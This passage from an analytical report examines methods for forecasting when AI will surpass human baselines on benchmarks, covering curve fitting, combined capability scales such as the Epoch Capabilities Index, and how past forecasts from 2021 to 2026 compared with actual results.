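| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 2026 | about 81% at the end of 2025; OpenAI stopped recommending it in February 2026 |
| RE-Bench (research engineering tasks of about eight hours) | 2027 | not due yet |
| FrontierMath | as early as 2027 | 87% on Tiers 1–3; Tier 4 saturated in September 2026 |
| Open-ended biology questions such as ProtocolQA | by 2030, with large uncertainty | not due yet |

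Epoch AI's FrontierMath projection was too slow, at least for Tier 4, the hardest problems. Models saturated that tier before the earliest year Epoch AI named, but they did so on the corrected edition of the benchmark. In the edition that Epoch AI used for its projection, faulty answer keys might have kept any model from solving Tier 4, which would have made the forecast impossible to fulfil.

Epoch AI's projection for SWE-bench Verified can't be clearly judged right or wrong either. The best score was around 70% when Epoch made the projection, and it rose by about 11 points in the following months. Then an OpenAI audit found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks. If all 82 were impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%, and the benchmark could never have been solved in the usual sense.

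Epoch AI noted that wrong answer keys might make a perfect score impossible, but expected little effect on the fit because most of its data points were well below any such ceiling. The ceiling does have little effect on the curve near the data, but it can shift the forecast date. In the worked example, curves with ceilings of 92% and 100% pass through the same two scores but cross 90% about 16 months apart. For RE-Bench, nobody knows the highest possible score, and Epoch AI used the low end of an estimate.

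The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the curves. Epoch AI projected only tests on which AI had begun to improve, so it gave no date for solving all benchmarks. If scores aren't rising, b is zero and (logit(H) − a) / b has no value. Epoch AI declined to give a timeline even for PutnamBench, a set of formal mathematical proofs, which already showed some early signs of progress. The projected dates therefore cover the easier benchmarks in any complete list, but the date for "every benchmark" depends on the harder ones, which have no projected dates.

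Progress can come soon even on a task that shows no trend yet. Finnveden declined to project ANLI in 2020 because GPT-3 had made little progress on it, and two years later PaLM made large gains. Epoch AI's example of a task without progress was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. According to 80,000 Hours, AI solved hundreds of important mathematical problems in October 2026, many of them decades old. These results are very recent and some may prove wrong, but if most are correct, AI went from no measurable trend to success in about 13 months. New tests without a trend also keep appearing. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that models performed poorly on it.

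### Signs of a weak fit

A projection from very few scores is unreliable, especially if the scores are close to zero. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the best model solved one of them in January 2025 and two in January 2026. A logistic curve through these scores reaches 90% 9.7 years after the first one. If the second model had solved three questions, the curve would reach 90% after 6.1 years, so one lucky answer can move the projected date by more than three and a half years. Epoch AI considers its method most suitable once scores have reached the middle of the range, but by then there may not be much time left to forecast. In a 2026 podcast, Epoch AI said that most benchmarks now saturate within months and very good ones last a year or two. A forecaster may have to either fit a curve to three or four scores or wait until the answer is known.

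Readers should also check how the forecaster chose the first and last dates in the data. Suppose the invented test had two earlier records, 30% in January 2023 and 34% in January 2024. A logistic curve fitted to all four scores reaches 90% in late 2030, while a curve fitted to only the last two reaches it in March 2028. Either window is defensible, but a forecaster who tries both and publishes the one that suits their argument has effectively picked the date. Forecasters should therefore choose the window in advance or show the results for several.

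Keeping only record scores can have a similar effect at the other end. If no model beats 60% in 2026, the list of records still ends in January 2026, and the projection is still March 2028. Adding the standing record of 60% as a data point for January 2027 moves the date to early 2031. The forecast should include the year without a record because it is evidence of a slowdown.

A change in training methods within the window is harder to deal with. Epoch AI gives the example of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought sudden gains on several benchmarks. A curve fitted across such a change mixes two rates of progress, and the forecaster has to decide which one will last. On METR's measure of task length, models would reach month-long tasks in August 2028 at the recent doubling time of four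 months, but in early 2030 at the seven months that 80,000 Hours gives for the period before 2024. Using only data from after the change gives the current rate, but it leaves fewer points and assumes no further change.

The last thing to check is how far the human baseline is from the ceiling. These are the dates when the trend on the invented test, with the original scores of 40% and 60%, would cross other human baselines.

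| Human baseline | Straight line | Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Logistic, ceiling of 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | January 2027 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 90% | July 2027 | March 2028 | July 2029 |
| 95% | October 2027 | February 2029 | never |
| 99% | December 2027 | March 2031 | never |

The choice among the three curves changes the date by at most five months if the baseline is 80%, but at 95% it determines whether the forecast gives a date at all. Finnveden's language tests had the same problem. One reading of the graph, in the discussion of his 2023 post, was that an average of 90% of the maximum would take about ten times as much compute as the models of the time had used, and 95% about 1,000 times as much. The last five points would then require a hundredfold increase in compute, or about three years at Epoch AI's growth rate.

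## Putting many benchmarks and human groups on one scale

The trend on a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to support a forecast for 2030, because a benchmark distinguishes between models only while their scores are well above chance and well below the maximum. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a common-sense test about which of two things a sentence refers to.

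*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts benchmarks on one scale by linking tests that some of the same models have taken. If several models have taken both an easy test and a harder one, their results show how much harder the second test is. Forecasters can then switch to the harder test when the easy one saturates and continue the same trend.

### From scores to a common scale

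The method gives each AI model a number for its capability, and each benchmark a number for its difficulty and another for its slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the same logistic curve that forecasters fit to single tests, but with capability instead of time on the horizontal axis. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means the questions are about equally hard, so a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

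Suppose model A has a capability of 1 and model B has a capability of 3. An easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and a hard test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. The formula gives these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | 12% |
| Model B | 95% | 88% |

For model A on the hard test, the sum is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, and σ(−2) is 12%.

Researchers work in the other direction, from scores to capabilities. If they fix the difficulty and slope of the easy test, the four scores in the table are enough to calculate the two capabilities and the difficulty and slope of the hard test. They can then place a newer model on the same scale even if it has taken only the hard test. If it scored 98%, its capability is about 3.9, and it would probably score about 98% on the easy test too.

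The same formula shows why scores near the ceiling are so uninformative. If model B had scored 96% on the easy test instead of 95%, its estimated capability would be 0.23 higher, whereas going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04. A lucky answer near the top therefore moves the estimate about six times as far as one in the middle of the range.

Capability and difficulty numbers are meaningful only relative to each other, because adding 1 to all of them leaves every predicted score unchanged. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

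Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. They then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They didn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability they found isn't built into the method.

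On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Some of its errors are systematic. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves working out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse.

The estimates are least reliable for the hardest tests. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the results show only that the test is very difficult, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty. The basic formula also assumes that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which ignores guessing and faulty answer keys. Because the method uses one total score per benchmark, splitting a benchmark in half would roughly double its influence without adding any questions.

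Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoid that last problem by applying almost the same formula to individual tasks. They also relate the scale to human working time. For 170 tasks that METR had timed with human experts, they estimated difficulty purely from which models succeeded, and found that each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human working time. From this they calculate that the length of task the best models can complete with 50% success doubles about every six months, compared with four to five months on Ho and colleagues' scale. They left out cybersecurity tasks that no model had solved because they could not reliably estimate how hard those were.

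### The rate of progress and the forecast for 2028

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If this trend continues for three years, the best models would reach a capability of around 4.4 in October 2028.

Ho and colleagues translate their capability forecast into tasks that would take a person 17 weeks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion uses the relation between their scores and METR's measure of task length, which puts GPT-5 at about three hours. It therefore extends that relation far beyond the models they had data for, so the 17-week figure is less trustworthy than the capability forecast.

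The forecast also assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3, models would reach 4.4 in 2031 instead of 2028. Compute is unlikely to stop growing altogether, but 80,000 Hours expects its growth to slow around 2030.

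Progress also sped up within the period they studied. The best-fitting line with one bend bends in April 2024, when the rate rises from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when Ho and colleagues tested this technique on invented data in which progress never accelerated, it wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, so one bend in one series is modest evidence. Growth in METR's separate measure of task length also sped up in 2024, which makes a real change more likely.

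### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI keeps a continuously updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one of Ho and colleagues' units equals about 24 ECI points. On this index, their rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year, and their forecast for October 2028 is about 192.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
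|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

These values come from Epoch AI, which finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training improved by only six points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration at 90% and dates it to April 2024, as Ho and colleagues do. It notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. But April was five months before the first reasoning models came out, so something else may have contributed.

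It is more certain that growth accelerated than by how much. GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide, so growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have been between zero and about seven points a year. Even seven points a year is only half the recent rate.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra the highest ECI, 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

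Differences of a point or two mean little because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 154.0 to 153.1 between editions, though the model hadn't changed. Some scores also come from developers, who may publish only flattering results or train their models for particular tests. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but neither step prevents developers from training for the tests.

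The index can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, the highest of any model. On software engineering it scores 164, three points behind Fable 5.1. These differences matter because a forecast about every benchmark depends on a model's weaker subjects.

At 14 points a year, the record would rise from 166 in September 2026 to about 227 by the end of 2030. The index alone doesn't show whether 227 is above or below human performance, because it includes no human scores.

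### Adding people to the scale

In March 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added human groups to the scale by treating each one as if it were another AI model. If domain experts score 81% on GPQA Diamond and 90% on MMLU, for example, the formula can estimate their capability from those scores just as it does for GPT-5. The Lab placed four groups on the scale (average people, skilled generalists, domain experts and top performers), along with committees of experts. It then drew a straight line through the capabilities of the three best models at each date.

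| Human group | Capability | When AI reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committees of domain experts | 2.97 | almost reached in early 2026 |
| Top performers | 4.53 | October 2027 (May 2027 to March 2028) |

The best model in the Lab's data was GPT-5, at 2.81. The dates imply that AI improves by about 0.8 units a year. This rate isn't directly comparable to Ho and colleagues' 0.55, because the Lab used different benchmarks and a different zero point, so the two units aren't the same size.

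The ten-month range for top performers is too narrow. It covers uncertainty about the AI trend but not about the human value of 4.53, which rests on two scores of 90%, one by the best player on GeoBench and the other by the olympiad gold medallist on MATH. Scores that high are in the flat part of the curve. On a test with a slope of 2, someone who scored 95% instead of 90% would be rated 0.37 units higher, and AI would pass them five or six months later. A few more correct answers from one person could therefore move the date by more than half the width of the published range.

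### The eight tests that broke the scale

To get these results, the Lab first removed eight of the 38 benchmarks: ARC-AGI, TriviaQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SimpleBench, VPCT and WinoGrande. Most people find these easy, and several were designed to be hard for AI.

When the Lab kept them, average people came out as more capable than skilled generalists or domain experts. The formula estimates difficulty mostly from AI models' scores, so a picture puzzle that most models fail is rated very hard. Average people had taken several such tests and scored 77% to 100%. Skilled generalists had mostly taken difficult technical tests, including GPQA Diamond, on which they scored 22%. Average people would do badly on GPQA, but there were no results for them on it, so their rating did not reflect this.

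The Lab tried to fix this by filling in some of the missing scores. It assumed that generalists and experts would score 100% on any benchmark where average people had scored above 90%. This moved most of the expert groups back above average people, but average people still ranked higher than they should have. The Lab suspects that the remaining error comes from the lack of scores for average people on hard tests.

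Missing data can't be the whole explanation, though. A person who can answer a doctoral chemistry question can almost always solve a simple physics puzzle, while an AI model may manage the first and fail the second. Because the formula gives each test-taker only one number, it has to rank everyone in the same order on every benchmark. Removing the eight tests gives a sensible order for people, but it also removes many of the tests on which AI was furthest behind. The October 2027 date therefore applies to technical and scientific benchmarks and can't be used as a forecast for every benchmark.

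### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the Lab put the human-friendly tests back and gave each test-taker four skills instead of one. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each skill counts towards its score:

expected score = chance + (1 − chance) × σ(weighted sum of skills − difficulty)

Here chance is the score from random guessing. An example with two skills shows the difference this makes. Suppose a person's skill levels are 2 for puzzle-solving and −1 for scientific knowledge, and an AI model's are 0 and 2. A puzzle test gives puzzle-solving a weight of 1.5 and knowledge a weight of 0, a four-option science test reverses those weights, and both tests have a difficulty of 1. The person scores 88% on the puzzles and 31% on the science, while the AI model scores 27% and 91%, a combination that no single scale could produce.

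The drawback is that the computer has to estimate many more numbers from very few scores. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, quite different sets of skills can explain the scores equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation gave different answers.

The Lab added two assumptions to narrow this down. The first is a strict rule that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every skill, and a committee at least as good as its members. The second is an expectation, which the results can override, that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four skills, and the method was much better than a single scale at predicting scores that had been held back.

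The Lab named the skills after looking at which tests depended on them most.

| Skill | Tests that define it | Best AI models in August 2026 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | probably above average people, about level with skilled generalists | domain experts by spring 2027, top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | above every human group, with 85% to 95% probability | already passed |
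| Agentic capabilities (long tasks of many steps) | SWE-bench Pro, Remote Labor Index, GBAEval | about level with skilled generalists | committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, AI2's ARC | below people, but only on paper | none |

The last row is mostly an artefact of missing data. Researchers stopped running the tests that best define this skill in about mid-2024, when many models already scored around 90%, so there are no results for current frontier models. The Lab therefore made no forecast for this skill. Running the old tests on new models would be cheap and would probably settle the matter.

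On the scale for scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 that the Lab includes ranks above every human group. Yet GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when PhDs in the field scored 81%, so the scale can't simply measure who does better on science tests. The likely reason is that the formula adds skills together, so it can attribute the experts' GPQA scores largely to fluid intelligence and give them a low value for scientific knowledge. The Lab itself thinks the scale mainly reflects breadth of recall. On the hazardous chemistry test, for instance, PhDs scored 43% and the best model 81%.

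The expert dates for fluid intelligence are based on very little evidence. None of the Lab's scores for domain experts or top performers come from the three puzzle tests that define the skill. The estimates for both groups depend on the rule that experts are at least as good as generalists, and on other tests that only partly draw on the skill. The group of top performers has also changed since March. The Lab now counts the olympiad gold medallist as a domain expert, and the top performers are the best GeoBench player and the highest-scoring person on BIG-Bench Hard. The dates of October 2027 and mid-2028 therefore refer to different people as well as different tests.

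### The runs that disagree

The dates in the table come from six of the ten runs. The other four found the same skills and explained the scores equally well, but placed the human groups differently. On agentic capabilities they put people 2.7 units lower on average, so AI would soon pass every group. On fluid intelligence they put people 0.7 units higher, so the best AI models are still below the average person.

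The six runs seem more believable on fluid intelligence. On ARC-AGI-2, the best model scores about 90%, compared with an average human score of 60%. VPCT may explain the opposite answer, because its average human score comes from three volunteers who all got perfect scores. There is less reason to prefer either answer on agentic capabilities, since few people have taken the tests. A proper human baseline for two or three of those tests would do more to establish the dates than another year of AI results.

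The uncertainty within the six runs is also large, with 95% intervals for some crossings extending as late as 2035. The Lab found that its method tends to overstate uncertainty about scores, so these intervals may be too wide, but that doesn't help in choosing between the two sets of runs.

### Which date decides "all"

Once an AI model's capability exceeds a human group's on the single scale, the formula predicts that the model will score higher on all benchmarks, not just most, however easy or hard they are. Taken literally, the March study therefore forecasts that AI will overtake top performers on every technical benchmark in the same month. Real scores scatter around the prediction, as the results for Claude and Gemini show, so AI would overtake top performers earlier on some tests and later on others.

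The formula predicts that an AI model will win on every benchmark only if it leads on all four skills. If it leads on three, humans can still win a benchmark that depends mainly on the fourth. The date for surpassing humans on all benchmarks is therefore the latest of the four skills' dates. Leaving aside the older tests, which have no date, this is about August 2026 for skilled generalists, roughly mid-2027 for domain experts, and no earlier than mid-2028 for top performers.

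All of these central dates fall at least 18 months before 2030. They support the fixed-list version of the forecast better than separate curves can, because they draw on results from many tests at once, including the ones that people find easy. They still fall well short of showing that the forecast will come true, given the gaps in the human data and the intervals that run past the deadline.

The dates also apply only to skills that existing tests measure and on which AI has made some progress. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, the scores can't show which skills it requires or how far away success is. If it requires a fifth skill, such as learning from experience over a long game, none of the four dates would apply to it.

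## Checking the forecasts against results up to December 2026

By late 2026, AI had passed the human baseline on all but a few of the best-known language and reasoning benchmarks. Forecasters have published dated predictions of benchmark scores since 2021, and enough of those dates have passed to check them. Most of the early predictions greatly underestimated progress. The later ones were closer, and some overestimated it.

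### Ten benchmarks and their human baselines

Several of the AI scores below are older than the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are best read as minimums.

| Benchmark | Human baseline | AI score | Model and date | Source of the AI score | Has AI passed it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.8% (an estimate for experts) | about 92% | o1, September 2024 | OpenAI (developer's own figure) | yes |
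| MATH | 90% (one olympiad gold medallist) | 99.2% on a 500-question version | top model in a 2026 comparison | Akhtar and colleagues | yes |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% or 81.2% (two groups of experts) | 96.3% | GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | yes |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 35% (teams, old edition) | 87% (corrected edition) | Claude Fable 5, mid-2026 | Epoch AI | yes, though the editions differ |
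| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% (crowd workers) or 98% (best tester) | 98% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by July 2026 | ARC Prize | yes for crowd workers, level with the best tester |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% (average) or 100% (panel) | 90.4% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | The Decoder | yes for the average, no for the panel |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% (panel) | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC Prize | no |
| SimpleBench | 83.7% (nine people) | slightly below the human average | leading models, 2026 | Epoch AI | not at that point |
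| OSWorld | 72.4% (students) | 72.6% | best system at the end of 2025 | Epoch AI | yes, barely |
| Humanity's Last Exam | none for the whole test | no human score to compare with | – | – | impossible to say |

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest case of a human baseline that AI has not yet beaten, but even that result depends on the harness, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed. On SimpleBench, the gap was small enough that a newer model may well have closed it. If these ten tests were the list, the fixed-list version of the forecast would not yet have come true.

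The OSWorld result is nearly a tie. The test has 361 computer tasks, so a lead of 0.2 points is less than one task. Epoch AI first recorded the best score at the end of 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Until the correction, people appeared to be six points ahead, although AI had already matched them.

Dates can cause the same problem. The World Internet Conference reported in November 2026 that some systems match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task. It groups its scores by when each model became available, though some of the testing happened later. A forecast that uses publication dates could count some of the same scores toward the following year.

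### The competition of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks every June from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy and combines their probabilities.

The forecasts for June 2022 were poor. The best model scored 6.9% on MATH when the forecasts were made. The forecasters predicted that this would rise to 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside the range the forecasters had given a 90% chance. On the other two tests, which involve images and video, the forecasts were 2.3 points too low and 3.8 points too high.

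The forecasters' longer-range prediction for MATH was even less accurate. They expected AI to score 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. A model came within two points of that three years early, and by 2025 models were scoring above 97% on the 500-question version.

Google published Minerva, a language model trained on a large amount of mathematical text, on the day the 2022 MATH forecast fell due. Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50%. If Google had published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, whether a forecast turns out too high or too low can depend on the exact date it is checked.

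Low pay probably doesn't fully explain why the forecasts were too low, although the prize money averaged only about $20 per person for each question. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, around $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH in 2026. The score that AI reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had thought it fairly unlikely that AI would do so well even four years later.

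Forecasters did better the following year. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions for June 2023, when the record stood at 69.6% on MATH and GPT-4 had reached about 86% on MMLU. This time he included his own forecasts. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so his median was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right, but their median for MMLU a year beforehand was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside their range.

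Minerva's results were already known by then, which made the 2023 forecasts easier. Steinhardt's record also covers only two benchmarks, which he admits is very few.

### A bet on seven milestones

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, put up to $1,000 behind slower progress in April 2022. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen. Four concerned language and reasoning:

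- more than 80% on every one of MMLU's 57 tasks
- more than 90% on MATH without a calculator
- more than 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with one attempt at each
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The others were a very large training run, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a self-driving Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

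They offered one bet at even odds that no more than one milestone would happen by 1 January 2026, and another at three to one in their favour that the same would hold until 1 January 2030. The even-odds bet is the better test, because the second is much weaker evidence of what they believed. They stood to win $3,000 or lose $1,000 on it, so it paid on average if they had more than a 25% chance of being right. Someone who thought that AI would probably reach several of the milestones by 2030 could still have offered it, and several commenters complained about this.

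Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett didn't think he had lost yet when he conceded. GPT-4's 86% on MMLU was an average, and the bet required more than 80% on every task.

Later events bore out the concession. AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad, and the 2025 scores on MATH were well above 90%, so at least two of the milestones had very probably happened before 2026 began. (The caveat is that the high MATH scores are for the 500-question version, and the bet specified the whole set.)

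In a comment preserved on the prediction-market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, Barnett says that he hadn't thought carefully about the bet's milestones, and that extrapolating past trends would have shown that his side would lose unless progress slowed a lot. He had also misremembered the score for random guessing on MMLU as 20%, when it is 25%.

### The 2022 tournament and the expert panel

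The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, ran a larger test the same year. It asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions) to forecast risks to humanity and some nearer-term developments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

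| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events given a 25% chance should happen about one time in four, so a single one happening doesn't make the forecaster wrong. But all four happening looks bad for both groups, because the chance of that was at most 8.6% by the experts' figures and at most 2.3% by the superforecasters'.

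Some of the superforecasters seem to have missed published results. According to Steinhardt, their first-round forecasts for MATH in 2024 gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, when Minerva had already reached 50%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the second round.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and successful forecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a similar lag. The experts' median forecast for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems, was 14%, though GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. Unexpectedly fast progress during the year can't explain the error, because the forecast was already below the existing record. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April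 and May, found that both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025, one from a survey and one from fitted curves, cover some of the same benchmarks.

The survey came from AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. In its review of the results, Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They were hardly a neutral sample and, if anything, were likely to predict too much progress.

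The curves came from Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who published in February. They predicted scores in two steps. A straight line related a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. A logistic curve then turned the rating into a benchmark score:

rating = c × date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

They fitted the line only to the best models at each date, and the curve to all models.

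Pimpale and colleagues had compared this method with five others on 38 older models. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points on the best models, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from date and 19.7 for predicting them from training compute through the Elo rating. One method did better, at 8.2 points. It replaced the Elo rating with a general capability score calculated from many benchmarks, but they could not use it for the actual forecast because too few frontier models had results on enough of the same benchmarks.

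Their two figures for SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 are separate forecasts, not the ends of a range. They forecast 54% for models in a simple harness with no special tuning, and 87% for models in the best harness anyone has built. Only the 87% forecast can be compared with a record score.

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
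| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73, simple harness only | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | – | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, which isn't scored in percentages, 0 matches the starting code a model receives and 1 matches a human expert's solution, so the result is above the human baseline. It comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models of the time might have scored higher.

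The survey did well overall. On the four tests scored in percentages, its median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. Assuming no change from the records known when the survey ended would have produced an average miss of 30 points. The median was too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other four tests, though only slightly on two of them.

The curves did about as well as their earlier trial suggested on SWE-bench Verified, where they were six points too high, and clearly worse on Cybench, where they were 16 points too low. The trial may have been a poor guide because it used mainly question-and-answer tests, while the forecasts were for tasks in which a model works through many steps with tools.

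### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third in the AI Digest survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that her forecasts for 2025 were too optimistic on every benchmark except FrontierMath. In January 2026 she published new forecasts for the end of the year.

Her median forecast for the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 169. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so 169 was close to a simple extrapolation. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, when steady growth toward 169 would have produced about 164. Two newer models have since scored higher. The forecast therefore looks good, though perhaps slightly low, but a two-point difference means little on this index.

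She guessed about 80% for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. By the middle of the year, Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on an edition of the test created after her forecast.

She also predicted that the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time would take a person 24 hours, up from just under five. By early March she already considered this clearly too low. The size of the error is unknown because, as she had noted in January, METR's tasks are too short to measure such times accurately. 80,000 Hours gives a figure of more than 16 hours for September, but this is only a lower bound.

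The rest of her list consisted of ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. She scored them early, in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). AI had clearly managed two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game with little help and solving every problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph request. It looked on track to make a four-minute film, and she couldn't tell whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the five unlikely tasks, she counted one, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, as achieved in spirit, though AI might not yet have been able to write the paper. AI was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

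Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her count shows them only a little ahead of schedule, mostly because of mathematics. Her probabilities implied that four of the likely tasks and one of the unlikely ones would be achieved by 31 December. By mid-August, about three likely tasks and one unlikely one had been. She relied heavily on two AI models to score the list, and she notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

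### Where the errors came from

A forecast can miss because AI improved at a different pace, or because something about the test changed. The record has plenty of both.

New training methods caused the largest forecasting errors. Minerva raised the MATH record by 43 points in one step, a jump that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend in earlier scores. OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models, raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% while the AI Digest survey was still open, about a week after Cotra had registered her answers. That is probably why her FrontierMath forecast was too low, although her other forecasts from that day were too high.

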